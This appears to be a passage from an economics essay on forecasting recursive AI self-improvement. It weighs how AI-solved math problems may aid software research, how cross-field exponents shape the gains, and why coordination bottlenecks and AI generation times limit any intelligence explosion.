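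ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance as judged by language models, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release addressed 90 of them. A list chosen for usefulness to AI research would have a very different mix of subjects. Of the 500 problems, 117 are in number theory and 73 in geometry and topology. Only 8 are in applied and computational mathematics and another 26 in a group that combines optimization with cryptography, coding and information theory, which together make up 7% of the list. Theoretical computer science has 57, but many of these concern what is possible in principle, and answering them would not make a program faster.

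Aaronson nevertheless expects some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understand them, and allows that AI could understand and apply them itself. Compressed sensing, a method for reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than a camera would normally take, is a precedent. *Applied Pure Mathematics* (Recht, 2026) describes how it drew on deep results in geometry and probability and led to faster MRI scans and better recommendation systems. The theorems relied on assumptions that engineers could not check, or on measuring systems that cost too much. They helped mainly by showing engineers which designs were worth trying. If this is typical, software researchers will gain more from the ideas behind the new proofs than from the theorems, and the gains will be hard to trace.

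The size of the benefit depends on the cross-field exponent, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, a tenfold improvement in mathematics would make software researchers 12% more productive. With an own β of 1.2, that would offset the slowdown from diminishing returns until software was about 1.8 times as good. With an exponent of 0.5, the same improvement would offset the slowdown until software was over 300 times as good. We cannot determine from the number of solved problems which exponent is closer to the true value, or whether mathematics has improved tenfold in any sense that matters to software.

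The surge is stronger evidence about which suppliers could keep pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI progress could accelerate narrowly in work that is easy to check, including mathematics, much of programming and the optimization of algorithms. For example, a computer can check a proof, and a programmer can time a compiler. Suppliers that do such work may well speed up along with AI software. Those that depend on physical experiments, such as materials science and chip manufacturing, probably won't speed up as much. Using the measured r for software would then be safest if most of software's past outside help came from the suppliers that speed up with it.

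Fishing out continues even in the fast group. OpenAI's model produced its 372 results after trying about 4,000 problems, and it would presumably do worse on the remaining problems because it has already solved the ones that were easiest for it. Mathematics will need better models to keep up its new pace, so its growth depends on AI software, as tools did in the example.

### Limits on forecasts from exponents

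All of these forecasts treat λ as constant. Trammell argues instead that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing that effort among many researchers and combining their results. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements in sequence.

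If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests distinguishing these outcomes by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

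Infinite growth at a finite date also requires the time from one AI system to its successor, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If instead the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

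In the example with both fields automated, the equations reach infinity after about six years. If every generation of AI took at least a month, at most about 74 generations would fit into that time, and each would add a finite improvement. Growth could still be faster than any exponential, since each generation could multiply software by a larger factor than the last. Forethought acknowledges that training a new system can take months, but argues that better algorithms could keep shortening training. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.
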